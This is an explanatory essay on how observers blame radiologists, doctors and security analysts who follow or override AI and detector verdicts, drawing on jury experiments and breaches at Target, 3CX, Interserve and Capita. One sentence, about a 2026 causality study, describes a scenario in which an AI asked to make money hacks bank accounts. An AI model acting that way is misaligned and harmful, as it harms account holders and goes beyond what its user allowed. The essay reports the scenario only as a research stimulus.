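Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues published the main experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults, of whom 652 judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and 682 judged one who had missed a cancer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* gives the single question they answered: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering "no" meant siding with the plaintiff suing the radiologist.

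Each story had five versions, which Bernstein's team assigned at random. One version did not include AI. In the other four, the AI either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports these results for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the plaintiff |
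|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and its "normal" results are wrong at a stated rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In every version of the experiment, the radiologist made the same mistake. Compared with using no AI, overriding a correct warning raised the share of readers who found the radiologist at fault by almost 20 percentage points. Agreeing with a wrong "normal" result lowered it by only six points, which could easily be chance with roughly 130 readers per version. The experiment is therefore good evidence that observers blame people more for overriding a correct machine, but weak evidence that they blame people less for agreeing with a wrong one, unless they also know the machine's error rate. Bernstein says that people who learned about the AI's errors also had more sympathy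 for radiologists who contradicted it.

The harsher judgment can be rational if jurors use the AI's result as evidence of how difficult the case was. If the AI found the bleed, the scan must have contained some sign of it, whereas a bleed that both the AI and the radiologist missed may have been very hard to see.

In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed the same kind of bleed. The AI had flagged it in both versions of the case. One group read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The other read that the radiologist looked at it both before and after seeing the AI's result, and found no bleeding either time. In the first group, 106 of 142 people (75%) faulted the radiologist, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. The difference is about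 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points (calculated here).

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that reading the scan twice reduced blame to about the level for a radiologist who had no AI. The reason is less clear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine, but deference is an odd explanation because the radiologist had rejected the machine's finding. Jurors may have given credit for forming an independent opinion or simply for looking twice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two versions differed in both respects. The researchers also did not test whether a double reading reduces blame when the AI misses the bleed too.

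### The same mistake with and without the machine's advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) varied the advice more systematically. A nationally representative sample of American adults read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

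In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults. They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent. The table groups both teams' results by the dose the doctor gave, so each pair of columns compares the same treatment with and without the AI's support. Higher ratings mean less blame.

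| Who judged | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI recommended the other | Larger dose, AI recommended it | Larger dose, AI recommended the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In a 2020 experiment, observers rated the same harmful treatment 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI supported it, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose separately raised the rating by 0.68 points. For an analyst, the closest equivalent to standard care is probably the security operations center's playbook. If the comparison holds, observers would blame an analyst who wrongly closed an alert least when both the playbook and the software supported closing it, and most when neither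 did.

By 2023, the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points among American adults, about a third of the earlier effect. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasize that the overall pattern held, but the size of the effect matters when predicting how much blame an analyst will face. They worded the question slightly differently, so attitudes to AI may not explain the whole drop. Tobia and colleagues had also excluded about a third of the people who finished their survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, though they report that including everyone gave similar results.

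The German physicians were more lenient than the American public, but they also judged a doctor more harshly for giving the larger dose against the AI's advice. The comparison for the standard dose was inconclusive. Professional knowledge evidently does not remove the penalty for overriding, although a sample of 248 physicians judging one cancer case is too narrow to establish how experts in general behave.

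In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let evaluators spend some of their own money to punish people who had really behaved selfishly. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, evaluators punished those who had ignored advice to be generous more, and those who had followed advice to be selfish less. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person. These results support the pattern that people are blamed more for overriding advice and less for following it. However, selfishness differs from error, because ignoring advice to be generous reveals something about a person's motives, while an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may have been trying to get it right.

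### Judging a decision when the ending is known

Every mock juror in the medical experiments knew that the patient had suffered harm. That knowledge can distort judgment in two ways.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the person deciding could not have known the result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They asked students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions, including one to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision higher if they read that the patient had survived than if they read that the patient had died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases.

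Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about one in three. Those told that the British had won put it at more than half, when asked how likely the victory had been from the facts in the account.

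Suppose an analyst closes 1,000 alerts that each have a 0.3% chance of being a real attack. With the costs used earlier, the organization's escalation threshold is 0.4%, so closing them all is the right decision. About three will still be attacks, and a reviewer will see only those three. A reviewer with hindsight bias will believe the chance was much higher than 0.3% and that the analyst should have noticed. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept the 0.3% and still think closing the alert was a poor decision.

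Recording the analyst's estimate at the time of the decision should therefore reduce hindsight bias more than outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's study were told the odds and still judged decisions by their results.

A "malicious" verdict on the ticket probably makes hindsight bias worse. A reader who knows about the breach sees the warning that somebody dismissed, but not the hundreds of similar warnings that came to nothing. This is a plausible reason for the penalty for overriding, but the radiology experiments did not test it. Learning from the outcome is not always a mistake, because when the ticket gives almost no reasons, a real attack is weak evidence that the analyst missed something.

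### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blamed person similarly protects the reputation of the system and the organization behind it. An analyst who must sign hundreds of "benign" verdicts in a shift would be an example if the employer treated a missed attack as the analyst's personal failure.

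Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the blame people initially place on AI. They gave 199 Americans stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a data loss, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% of participants gave the AI a share. All participants were then told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and were asked to divide the blame again.

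In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company. The figure depends on how the researchers calculated the movement. The study also had no comparison group that divided the blame twice without the explanation, so some participants may simply have changed their minds. Still, the result matters for a SOC, where managers can't discipline the software and must place any blame for its errors on the analyst, the vendor, themselves or nobody.

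Other evidence suggests that people take the human's lack of control into account. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave 300 adults a story about an inappropriate legal decision. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had only organized documents, 4.44 when it had made a recommendation that the reviewer could check and reject, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had mainly looked for procedural errors. In that last case, they rated the AI's responsibility higher than the reviewer's, at 4.76.

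Participants did not put all the blame on that last reviewer, who resembles an analyst approving verdicts in bulk. But the three stories differed in the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the opportunity to intervene, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Participants also knew exactly how little the reviewer could do, while someone reading a closed ticket may see only a signature.

People may also blame the organization more when AI is involved. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In the larger one, with about 600 participants, the hospital's average responsibility rating was 4.82 when a doctor had worked alone and 5.59 when the AI had. The study also tested three ways for the doctor and AI to work together. The rating was 5.68 in the arrangement labeled autonomous, 5.38 in the sequential one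 and 4.87 in the interactive one. Intentions to complain followed a similar pattern.

Having a doctor involved therefore did little by itself to protect the hospital. According to the University of Cambridge, where the lead researchers work, negative reactions eased when people saw doctors collaborating with the AI instead of just relying on it. An employer that makes analysts approve verdicts they have no time to check may gain little protection from that approval. These ratings concern only the hospital, though, and blame could rise for both the hospital and the doctor at once.

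Observers may blame a machine more when it acts alone. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI to make money, and the AI did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the AI more severely than the user and thought it was better able to foresee the harm. Software that closes alerts under a manager's policy has far less freedom, so observers would probably be less lenient toward the manager than participants were toward the user.

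Attaching the software's explanation to a ticket may not change how observers divide the blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that simple explanations from an AI did not affect how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users. Participants blamed developers and users heavily. Their blame of the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame machines.

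Analysts also judge their own responsibility. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine buying a disappointing phone on the advice of either a shop clerk or a website's algorithm. In one scenario, participants rated their responsibility for the choice at 8.1 out of 10 after the clerk's advice and 6.4 after the algorithm's. If analysts feel the same way about software, they may check its verdicts less carefully than a colleague's. This is weak evidence, because the researchers kept only 38 of their 85 participants and found no significant differences in regret, guilt or disappointment.

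### Predictions for the four analyst errors

The medical experiments suggest the following order of blame for the four analyst errors, starting with the most.

| Analyst's error | Closest medical case | Predicted blame |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides "malicious" and closes a real attack | Radiologist rejects the AI's correct finding | Highest |
| Follows "benign" and closes a real attack | Radiologist and AI both miss the bleed | About the same as without software, or lower if the software is known to be reliable |
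| Overrides "benign" and escalates a harmless alert | None, as every story ended in injury | Low |
| Follows "malicious" and escalates a harmless alert | None, as every story ended in injury | Lowest |

The predictions for needless escalations are guesses based on outcome bias and the general penalty for overriding. One needless escalation takes a few minutes of a client's time, so observers have little reason to look for someone to blame. Blame would more likely build up as an analyst repeats the error.

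We can apply the threshold formula to the brain-bleed results if we assume that an analyst's expected penalty rises and falls with the share of jurors who found fault. On a normal day, the analyst in the earlier example has an escalation threshold of 16.7%. It falls to about 13% when closing the alert would override a "malicious" verdict, and rises to about 18% when closing it would follow a "benign" one. These shifts are much smaller than in the earlier example, where overriding tripled the penalty. If reviewers know that the software's "benign" verdicts are rarely wrong, the threshold rises to about 25%, so an analyst would dismiss noticeably more alerts.

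Even so, half of the jurors faulted the radiologist who had agreed with the AI. An analyst who cares only about avoiding blame would therefore do best to escalate every alert, whatever the software's verdict, and pressure to close alerts would have to come from something else, such as ticket targets. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says that radiologists have a similar incentive not to contradict the AI, because an error would count against them, and that patients then bear the cost of extra scans and tests.

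### From one scan to hundreds of alerts

A SOC manager might blame an analyst more or less than a juror would. Managers understand how noisy detectors are and may know the analyst's usual work. The German physicians' leniency suggests that professionals make some allowance for one another. But those physicians had no stake in the case. A manager may have bought the software or set the closure targets, and blaming the analyst would divert attention from those decisions. A client is closer to a juror, with little technical knowledge and an obvious injury.

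Jurors also judged a single scan, but radiologists read many scans and analysts handle many alerts. A fair assessment should therefore account for how often someone makes mistakes as well as whether they made this one. A manager could look up how many "malicious" verdicts an analyst had overridden and how many of those overrides had caused trouble. None of the experiments gave participants a record like that, so we don't know whether it would soften their judgment.

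The radiologist and the AI also looked at the same image, whereas security analysts often have information the software lacks. On 12 of the university tickets that Banstola and colleagues studied, the analyst had to identify the device, user or payload by hand. Overriding is easier to defend when the analyst had such information and recorded it in the ticket.

The largest difference may be how often the machine is wrong. Most people probably assume medical AI is accurate, and Bernstein suspects that jurors penalized radiologists partly because they thought AI was almost infallible. Few people who work with a noisy detector would make that mistake. If 99 of every 100 "malicious" verdicts are false alarms, reviewers may well forgive an analyst for overriding one, especially if they have dismissed many such alerts themselves.

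Observers might be too forgiving of the analyst, because the detector's poor record makes the override look reasonable. A 1% chance of a real attack is still above the organization's 0.4% threshold, so the override was wrong unless the analyst had some further reason to think the alert harmless.

"Benign" verdicts have the opposite problem. Jurors were more lenient when they knew how rarely the AI's "normal" results were wrong. But where attacks are rare, few "benign" verdicts are wrong even if the program closes every alert. A reviewer who knew only that error rate would probably excuse the analyst for trusting the program. To judge whether that trust was sensible, the reviewer would also need to know what share of real attacks the program catches.

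## Who was held responsible after breaches in which alerts were dismissed

The mock jurors judged invented cases and knew exactly what the software had found. After a real breach, outsiders have to work that out from testimony, regulators' notices and company statements. For a few breaches, these records are detailed enough to trace an alert from the software to the people who handled it and to show who was held responsible. This was usually the company. Two executives left one of the companies, but no official document names an analyst.

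### Correct warnings taken for false alarms

In November 2013, attackers entered the network of Target, a large American retailer, using credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the cash registers to copy payment card data, and on November 30 they installed a second program to send the data out. Target's new malware detector, made by the security company FireEye, raised an alert.

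*Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014) reports that a team in Bangalore monitoring Target's computers around the clock saw the alert and flagged it to the company's security operations center in Minneapolis, which did not react. The Bloomberg Businessweek reporters had spoken to more than ten former Target employees and eight other people who knew about the attack.

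*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a US Senate Commerce Committee staff report, also concluded that Target appeared to have missed several correct warnings. According to the report, FireEye raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed a version of the program. Symantec's antivirus software had also flagged the same server around November 28. The staff relied on press coverage and published expert analyses, including the Bloomberg article, so their report is not independent confirmation. It also omits the handover from Bangalore, for which the reporters' interviews are the only source.

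Target gave a different account of what happened in Minneapolis. In Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, a spokeswoman says the team evaluated the intruders' activity and decided that "it did not warrant immediate follow up". Target's chief financial officer told senators much the same in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (Mulligan, 2014), and added that the company was asking "hard questions" about those judgments. On this account, analysts reviewed the evidence and misjudged it, which is easier to excuse than never looking. Target has not published the ticket, so outsiders can't tell how carefully anyone looked.

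The alert gave the analysts little information. It had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff acknowledged that a team used to frequent alarms might have thought it was false. FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off. Experts quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function sometimes flagged harmless data as malware and could halt email and web traffic.

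Target learned of the theft on December 12, when the Justice Department called. The thieves took the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million people.

Beth Jacob, Target's chief information officer, resigned on March 5, 2014. eWeek's *Target Breach's Latest Victim Is the Company's CEO* describes her resignation as part of the fallout. Gregg Steinhafel, the chief executive, left two months later. In its announcement, Target's board (2014) said that he had "held himself personally accountable" and thanked him for his leadership. Mulligan, who had testified about the analysts' judgments, became interim chief executive.

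The breach was probably only one reason for Steinhafel's departure. The board's announcement also mentioned difficulties with Target's expansion into Canada, and a former senior executive quoted in Fortune's *Target's CEO is out but why* (2014) called the breach "simply the tip of the spear" after years of other problems.

Target later paid $18.5 million to settle an investigation by 47 states and the District of Columbia (Connecticut Attorney General, *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach*, 2017). The company put its total costs from the breach at $292 million, of which insurers covered $90 million (Star Tribune, *Target reaches $18.5 million settlement with states over data breach*).

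Ten years after the Target breach, 3CX dismissed warnings about its own product. The company makes phone software for more than 600,000 business customers, and in March 2023 attackers hid malware in an official update of its desktop app. SentinelOne, a program that watches computers for malicious behavior, began flagging the app. On March 22 a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether others were getting the alerts. Customers there decided the alerts were false positives and set SentinelOne to allow the app. 3CX's support team knew about the alerts but took no action for a week, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*.

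Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. He told The Register, in comments repeated in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), that the team had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus programs. VirusTotal gave it "the all clear", so the team considered the alert a false positive, which he said was not unusual for this type of app. A second check a few days later gave the same result.

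3CX overrode one "malicious" verdict by following many "benign" ones. Antivirus programs that mostly look for known malware are likely to miss the same new attack, so twenty "benign" verdicts from them are much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones.

The malware was also hard to recognize. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* recounts that the company's software blocked the update, customers complained, and its researchers needed almost a day to work out what the software had detected. The account advertises the product, but it also shows that specialists were puzzled at first. Still, 3CX waited a week, much longer than those researchers needed to find an answer.

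According to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*, however, Galea said the issue was reported to 3CX on the evening of March 29, the day several security companies published alerts about the app. He may have meant the first confirmed report, since customers had been posting about the detections for a week. The delay appears to have led to no fine or publicly announced dismissal.

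### When the antivirus reported success

On April 1, 2020, an employee of Interserve, a British construction group, opened a phishing email while working from home and installed malware. The company's antivirus software removed some of the files and reported that the removal had succeeded. The security team accepted the report without investigating, but the attacker still had access to the computer.

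Two days later the attacker broke into a server. At the start of May, they compromised 283 systems, uninstalled the antivirus software and encrypted personnel databases holding records on up to 113,000 people. Interserve found out during a routine maintenance check.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Interserve £4.4 million in 2022. According to the ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice*, Interserve blamed the antivirus report for its security team's failure to investigate. The Commissioner rejected this excuse because Interserve's own standards required it to rebuild affected systems and find the root cause after an incident. The security team had treated the report as a verdict on the whole computer, though it covered only some files.

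Interserve got no visible credit for agreeing with its software, unlike some of the radiologists in the jury experiments. The Commissioner reduced the penalty because of the steps Interserve took after the attack and the scale of its response, and increased it because the company had not followed its own policies. One regulator's decision can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that trusting software is a poor defense when a written procedure requires a check.

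The missed investigation was one of seven failings, which also included unsupported operating systems and more than 280 users with powerful administrator rights. The Commissioner accepted that no failing on its own had necessarily caused the breach or justified a fine. The notice therefore doesn't establish that the company would have avoided the £4.4 million fine if an analyst had looked further on April 1.

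The Commissioner also found that senior managers had not adequately checked whether staff followed the company's policies. Interserve appointed a chief information officer in May 2020 and a chief information security officer in June. The notice lists these appointments as improvements but does not state whether anyone lost their job.

### An alert that waited 58 hours

At Capita, a large British outsourcing company, the alert was correct and nobody seems to have judged it harmless, but the company was slow to act on it. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the times.

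| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22nd, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file |
| 22nd, 08:00 | Detection software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22nd, about 08:50 | The SOC receives an automatic "missed SLA" alert about the response target |
| 22nd, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with a powerful administrator account |
| 23rd, 13:06 | Software detects malware collecting passwords on the computer |
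| 24th, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines the computer |
| 29th–30th | The attacker steals data on 6.7 million people |
| 31st | The attacker deploys ransomware |

Capita aimed to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within one hour, but it took 58 hours and 7 minutes to quarantine this computer. The Commissioner found that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have contained the attack. This finding about cause is much firmer than the one at Interserve. It is based on the attacker having needed more than four hours to get the administrator account.

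At the time, the SOC often had one analyst per shift, while the Commissioner considered three typical for a company of Capita's size. The public version of the notice omits the number of daily alerts, but it cites a benchmark of three to five analysts per shift for a SOC that handles about 200 alerts a day. With three eight-hour shifts, one analyst would have about seven minutes for each alert, and a team of three would have almost 22.

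Capita objected that the SOC had been unusually busy, and high-priority alerts were at twice their average level in the three weeks before the attack. But from November 2022 to March 2023, the SOC met the one-hour target for only 19% to 29% of these alerts each month, and it did worse in December and January, when there were fewer of them.

Capita also argued that its software had stopped the suspicious process at once. The Commissioner replied that Capita had not mentioned this in earlier answers, and that the process had run long enough to install two hacking tools. A person still had to disconnect the computer.

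Capita also objected that the one-hour target was a deliberately ambitious internal goal and not the regulator's concern. The Commissioner disagreed and compared it with the published targets of 16 other SOC services, which averaged 68 minutes. If regulators can use a missed internal target as evidence, companies have a reason to set easier ones. Comparing targets across services reduces that incentive, because an unusually lax target would stand out.

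No single analyst could have caused the delay. If the SOC worked eight-hour shifts, the alert passed through at least seven of them. The Commissioner blamed problems in the SOC as a whole, such as inadequate staffing, poor training or inefficient processes. Senior managers had known about the SOC's poor performance, and a request for more money made in September 2022 was approved the following January. The attacker also exploited a weakness in how Capita managed administrator accounts, which had been flagged at least three times before, according to the ICO's *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

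In April 2025, the Commissioner proposed fines totaling £45 million. Capita paid £14 million after arguing its case, admitting the infringements and agreeing not to appeal. The Independent reported that Capita had estimated in 2023 that the attack could cost it up to £25 million.

### A false alarm that became national news

Burlington Electric, a city-owned utility in Vermont, faced a problem after acting on an alert instead of dismissing it. On December 29, 2016, the US government published technical details of Russian hacking, including internet addresses for companies to look for in their records. The next day, the utility found that one of its laptops had contacted a listed address. It isolated the laptop, which was not connected to the systems that run the electricity grid, and told federal officials.

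Somebody then told the Washington Post about the alert, and the newspaper reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. It soon corrected the story. A few days later, it reported that an employee had triggered the alert by checking a Yahoo email account, and that investigators had found no evidence of Russian hackers targeting the utility.

The utility's staff had done what the government asked. A match with a listed address is weak evidence, because ordinary websites and attackers can use the same address, but reporting it to people who knew more was sensible. The alert came to seem more serious as it passed from the utility to officials and then to a reporter, although nobody had found new evidence. Critics mostly blamed the newspaper and the anonymous officials who talked to it. Needless escalations rarely attract this much attention, and even in this case the person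 who first noticed the match seems to have escaped public blame.

### Why no analyst is named

The table compares the consequences that became public.

| Case | Software's report | What people did | Who left | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Malware on a server | One team escalated; another took no immediate action | Chief information officer and chief executive | Target, with $90 million from insurers |
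| 3CX | Malicious behavior in its app | Checked elsewhere and dismissed the alerts | Nobody, publicly | No known fine |
| Interserve | Malware removed | Did not investigate | Not stated | Interserve, a £4.4 million fine |
| Capita | High-priority malware alert | Took 58 hours to quarantine the computer | Not stated | Two Capita companies, £14 million in fines |
| Burlington Electric | Match with a listed address | Isolated the laptop and told officials | Nobody, publicly | No known fine |

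Official findings in these cases are against organizations, partly because of the law. The data protection rules behind both ICO fines impose duties on companies that hold personal data or process it for others. The Commissioner could not have used them to fine an analyst for a bad verdict, however careless, so the absence of names in the notices doesn't mean investigators thought the analysts had done well.

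The question an investigator has to answer also affects who is held responsible. The mock jurors had to judge one radiologist, but the Commissioner had to decide whether a company's security was adequate, and found fault with staffing, training and management. A manager who asks only why the analyst closed the same ticket may never consider staffing.

There appears to be no public record of any employer disciplining or dismissing an individual analyst for wrongly closing an alert. Such cases may well have gone unreported, because employers rarely announce discipline and a severance agreement can require both sides to keep quiet. They would be most likely to surface if an analyst challenged the dismissal in court. Mulligan told senators that Target was examining "whether we had the right personnel in the right positions", which could have had consequences for people in the SOC, but Target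 never said publicly whether it punished anyone there.

For the threshold formula, this means that the organization's losses are sometimes public while the analyst's penalty almost never is.

No published inquiry appears to have examined a breach in which an AI triage program closed the alert. The nearest precedent is Interserve, where no one investigated because the software automatically reported success. The Commissioner held the company responsible for failing to check the software's work. A company that lets AI close alerts might face the same criticism, especially if its own procedures still require someone to check.

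### Whether a provider pays for a missed alert

In March 2014, after the Target breach, two banks sued Target and Trustwave, a security company, alleging that Trustwave had monitored the retailer's network and failed to catch the intruders. Trustwave's chief executive denied that it had monitored the network. The banks soon withdrew the suit, so no court in that case decided what a managed security provider owes for a missed alert.

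The Capita decision comes closer to a ruling on responsibility, though it came from a regulator. Of the £14 million in fines, £6 million was for Capita's pensions subsidiary, which held data on 5.7 million people for pension schemes. The subsidiary relied on its parent company for security, but it was still liable because UK law requires companies that process data for others to protect that data. The regulator also noted that the pension schemes had security duties of their own.

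The subsidiary's fine is weak evidence about what would happen to a provider that wrongly closed a client's alert. The subsidiary was fined over data that it held itself, but when a provider only monitors a client's network, the client holds most of the data and decides how to protect it.

A client that sued for breach of contract would have to identify a term that the provider broke. Capita, which also sells SOC services to other organizations, told the ICO that it had no standard response time across its client contracts and that some contracts specified none. Without an agreed time, the client would have to show that a delay of 58 hours was unreasonable by general standards. AI terms like Binary Defense's would make the claim even harder to prove.

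Even a clear promise doesn't settle whether breaking it caused the breach. At Interserve, the Commissioner would not say that any one of the seven failings had necessarily led to the breach. A provider in the same position could argue that the client's outdated servers and excess administrators would have let the attacker succeed anyway.

### The closures nobody investigates

The wrong decisions at Target, 3CX, Interserve and Capita all became public because attacks succeeded. An inquiry works back from a breach to the alert that someone dismissed, so it never examines the many similar alerts that people dismissed correctly. Because of this selection problem, even an investigator with no hindsight bias would lack information needed to judge the decision.

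The public debate has been about a handful of the events that Target's SOC staff set aside. According to Mulligan's testimony, Target's systems logged more than a billion activities a day. Software reduced these to a few hundred events for the SOC, whose staff opened dozens of cases. If that meant 300 events and 40 cases, staff set aside about 260 events a day, or nearly 8,000 between the break-in on November 12 and the Justice Department's call on December 12.

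Suppose two security operations centers each dismiss alerts named "malware.binary" for a month, and four of those alerts turn out to be part of a breach. These numbers are invented.

| | SOC A | SOC B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts with this name dismissed | 20 | 20,000 |
| Real attacks among them | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that a dismissed alert was real | 20% | 0.02% |
| Right decision at a 0.4% threshold | Escalate | Close |
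| Warnings an inquiry would find | 4 | 4 |

An inquiry that looked only at the breach would describe SOC A and SOC B in the same words, even though SOC A was reckless and SOC B was following a sensible policy. The Senate staff nearly made this point when they wrote that Target's team might have suspected a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", but they did not know how often it raised alarms.

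An investigator also has to compare the dismissed alert with the right set of alerts. If the reporters' account is correct, someone in Bangalore had already escalated the alert that the team in Minneapolis set aside. An escalated alert is usually more likely to be real than one straight from the detector, so the fair comparison is with Bangalore's other escalations. If most of those were harmless, the decision in Minneapolis would look more reasonable.

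Counting ignored alerts can exaggerate the number of mistakes. At the retailer Neiman Marcus, hackers set off almost 60,000 alarms that staff took for false positives. If somebody had decided once that this kind of alarm was harmless, that single error could explain why staff dismissed them all. Target's failure to act on several FireEye alerts may have a similar explanation.

In the week 3CX's mistake came to light, Microsoft's security software flagged many harmless Zoom links as malicious. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, cited both events as examples of how hard it is for security teams to rely on outside software. Analysts who dismissed the Zoom alerts were right, and nobody held an inquiry into how carefully they had checked, though some may have reasoned no better than 3CX did.

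In *False positive EDR System Alert*, another thread on 3CX's forum, a customer reports that a different security product has flagged the desktop app. 3CX staff ask for details, receive no update and mark the case as a false positive, partly because they have had no similar reports. They also tell the customer to keep asking the security vendor for an explanation. Closing the case may well have been correct, but a customer's silence is poor evidence that software is safe, and the thread would reflect badly on 3CX if an attack had followed.

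Famous breaches also give a misleading idea of costs. The threshold formula needs an average cost across attacks, including those that fail or do little damage. If a SOC instead used Target's net cost of $202 million, and $200 as the cost of a needless escalation, its threshold would be about one in a million and its analysts would have to escalate almost everything.

The selection problem doesn't make every finding unfair. In the Capita case, the Commissioner examined how quickly the SOC had responded to all its high-priority alerts over several months, most of which had nothing to do with the breach. The SOC would have missed its target about three-quarters of the time even if nobody had attacked. But those figures measure only speed, and nobody has published how many of the alerts that Capita's analysts closed as harmless were real attacks.

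## Reviews and measures that change what analysts are punished for

A supervisor who wants better decisions has to hold analysts accountable during everyday work, before any breach inquiry, when nobody knows which closed alerts were attacks. Outcome accountability means judging analysts by how their decisions turned out, while process accountability means judging how they made them, for instance whether they checked who owned a computer before closing an alert about it.

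### Whether accountability makes people check the machine

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated-flight experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

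In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. According to *Check the box!* (2023), which reviews this research, people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated aid more and showed less bias. A closure target makes analysts answer mainly for their speed, so this result gives no reason to expect such a target to make them more careful.

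Later experiments have been less encouraging. *Check the box!* also reports a new experiment, in which 93 participants, mostly students, chose job applicants using a dashboard that wrongly rated three in ten of them. Some participants read that they were responsible for the decision, had to verify the dashboard's ratings and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. They reported feeling more responsible than the control group (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale) but didn't check more. Participants who instead read that such systems make errors did check more.

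*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* had a better result with 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80%, but accountability eliminated the difference. In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious.

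These experiments were also short. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which matters for analysts who handle alerts every working day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, among other things. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment on people using an AI forecasting tool, is due to run until December 2027.

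### Who is asking, and when

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability research helps explain the mixed results. People tend to think more self-critically when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. If they know what that person wants to hear, they often shift their views to match. If they learn that they must explain themselves only after committing to a decision, they are more likely to defend what they did.

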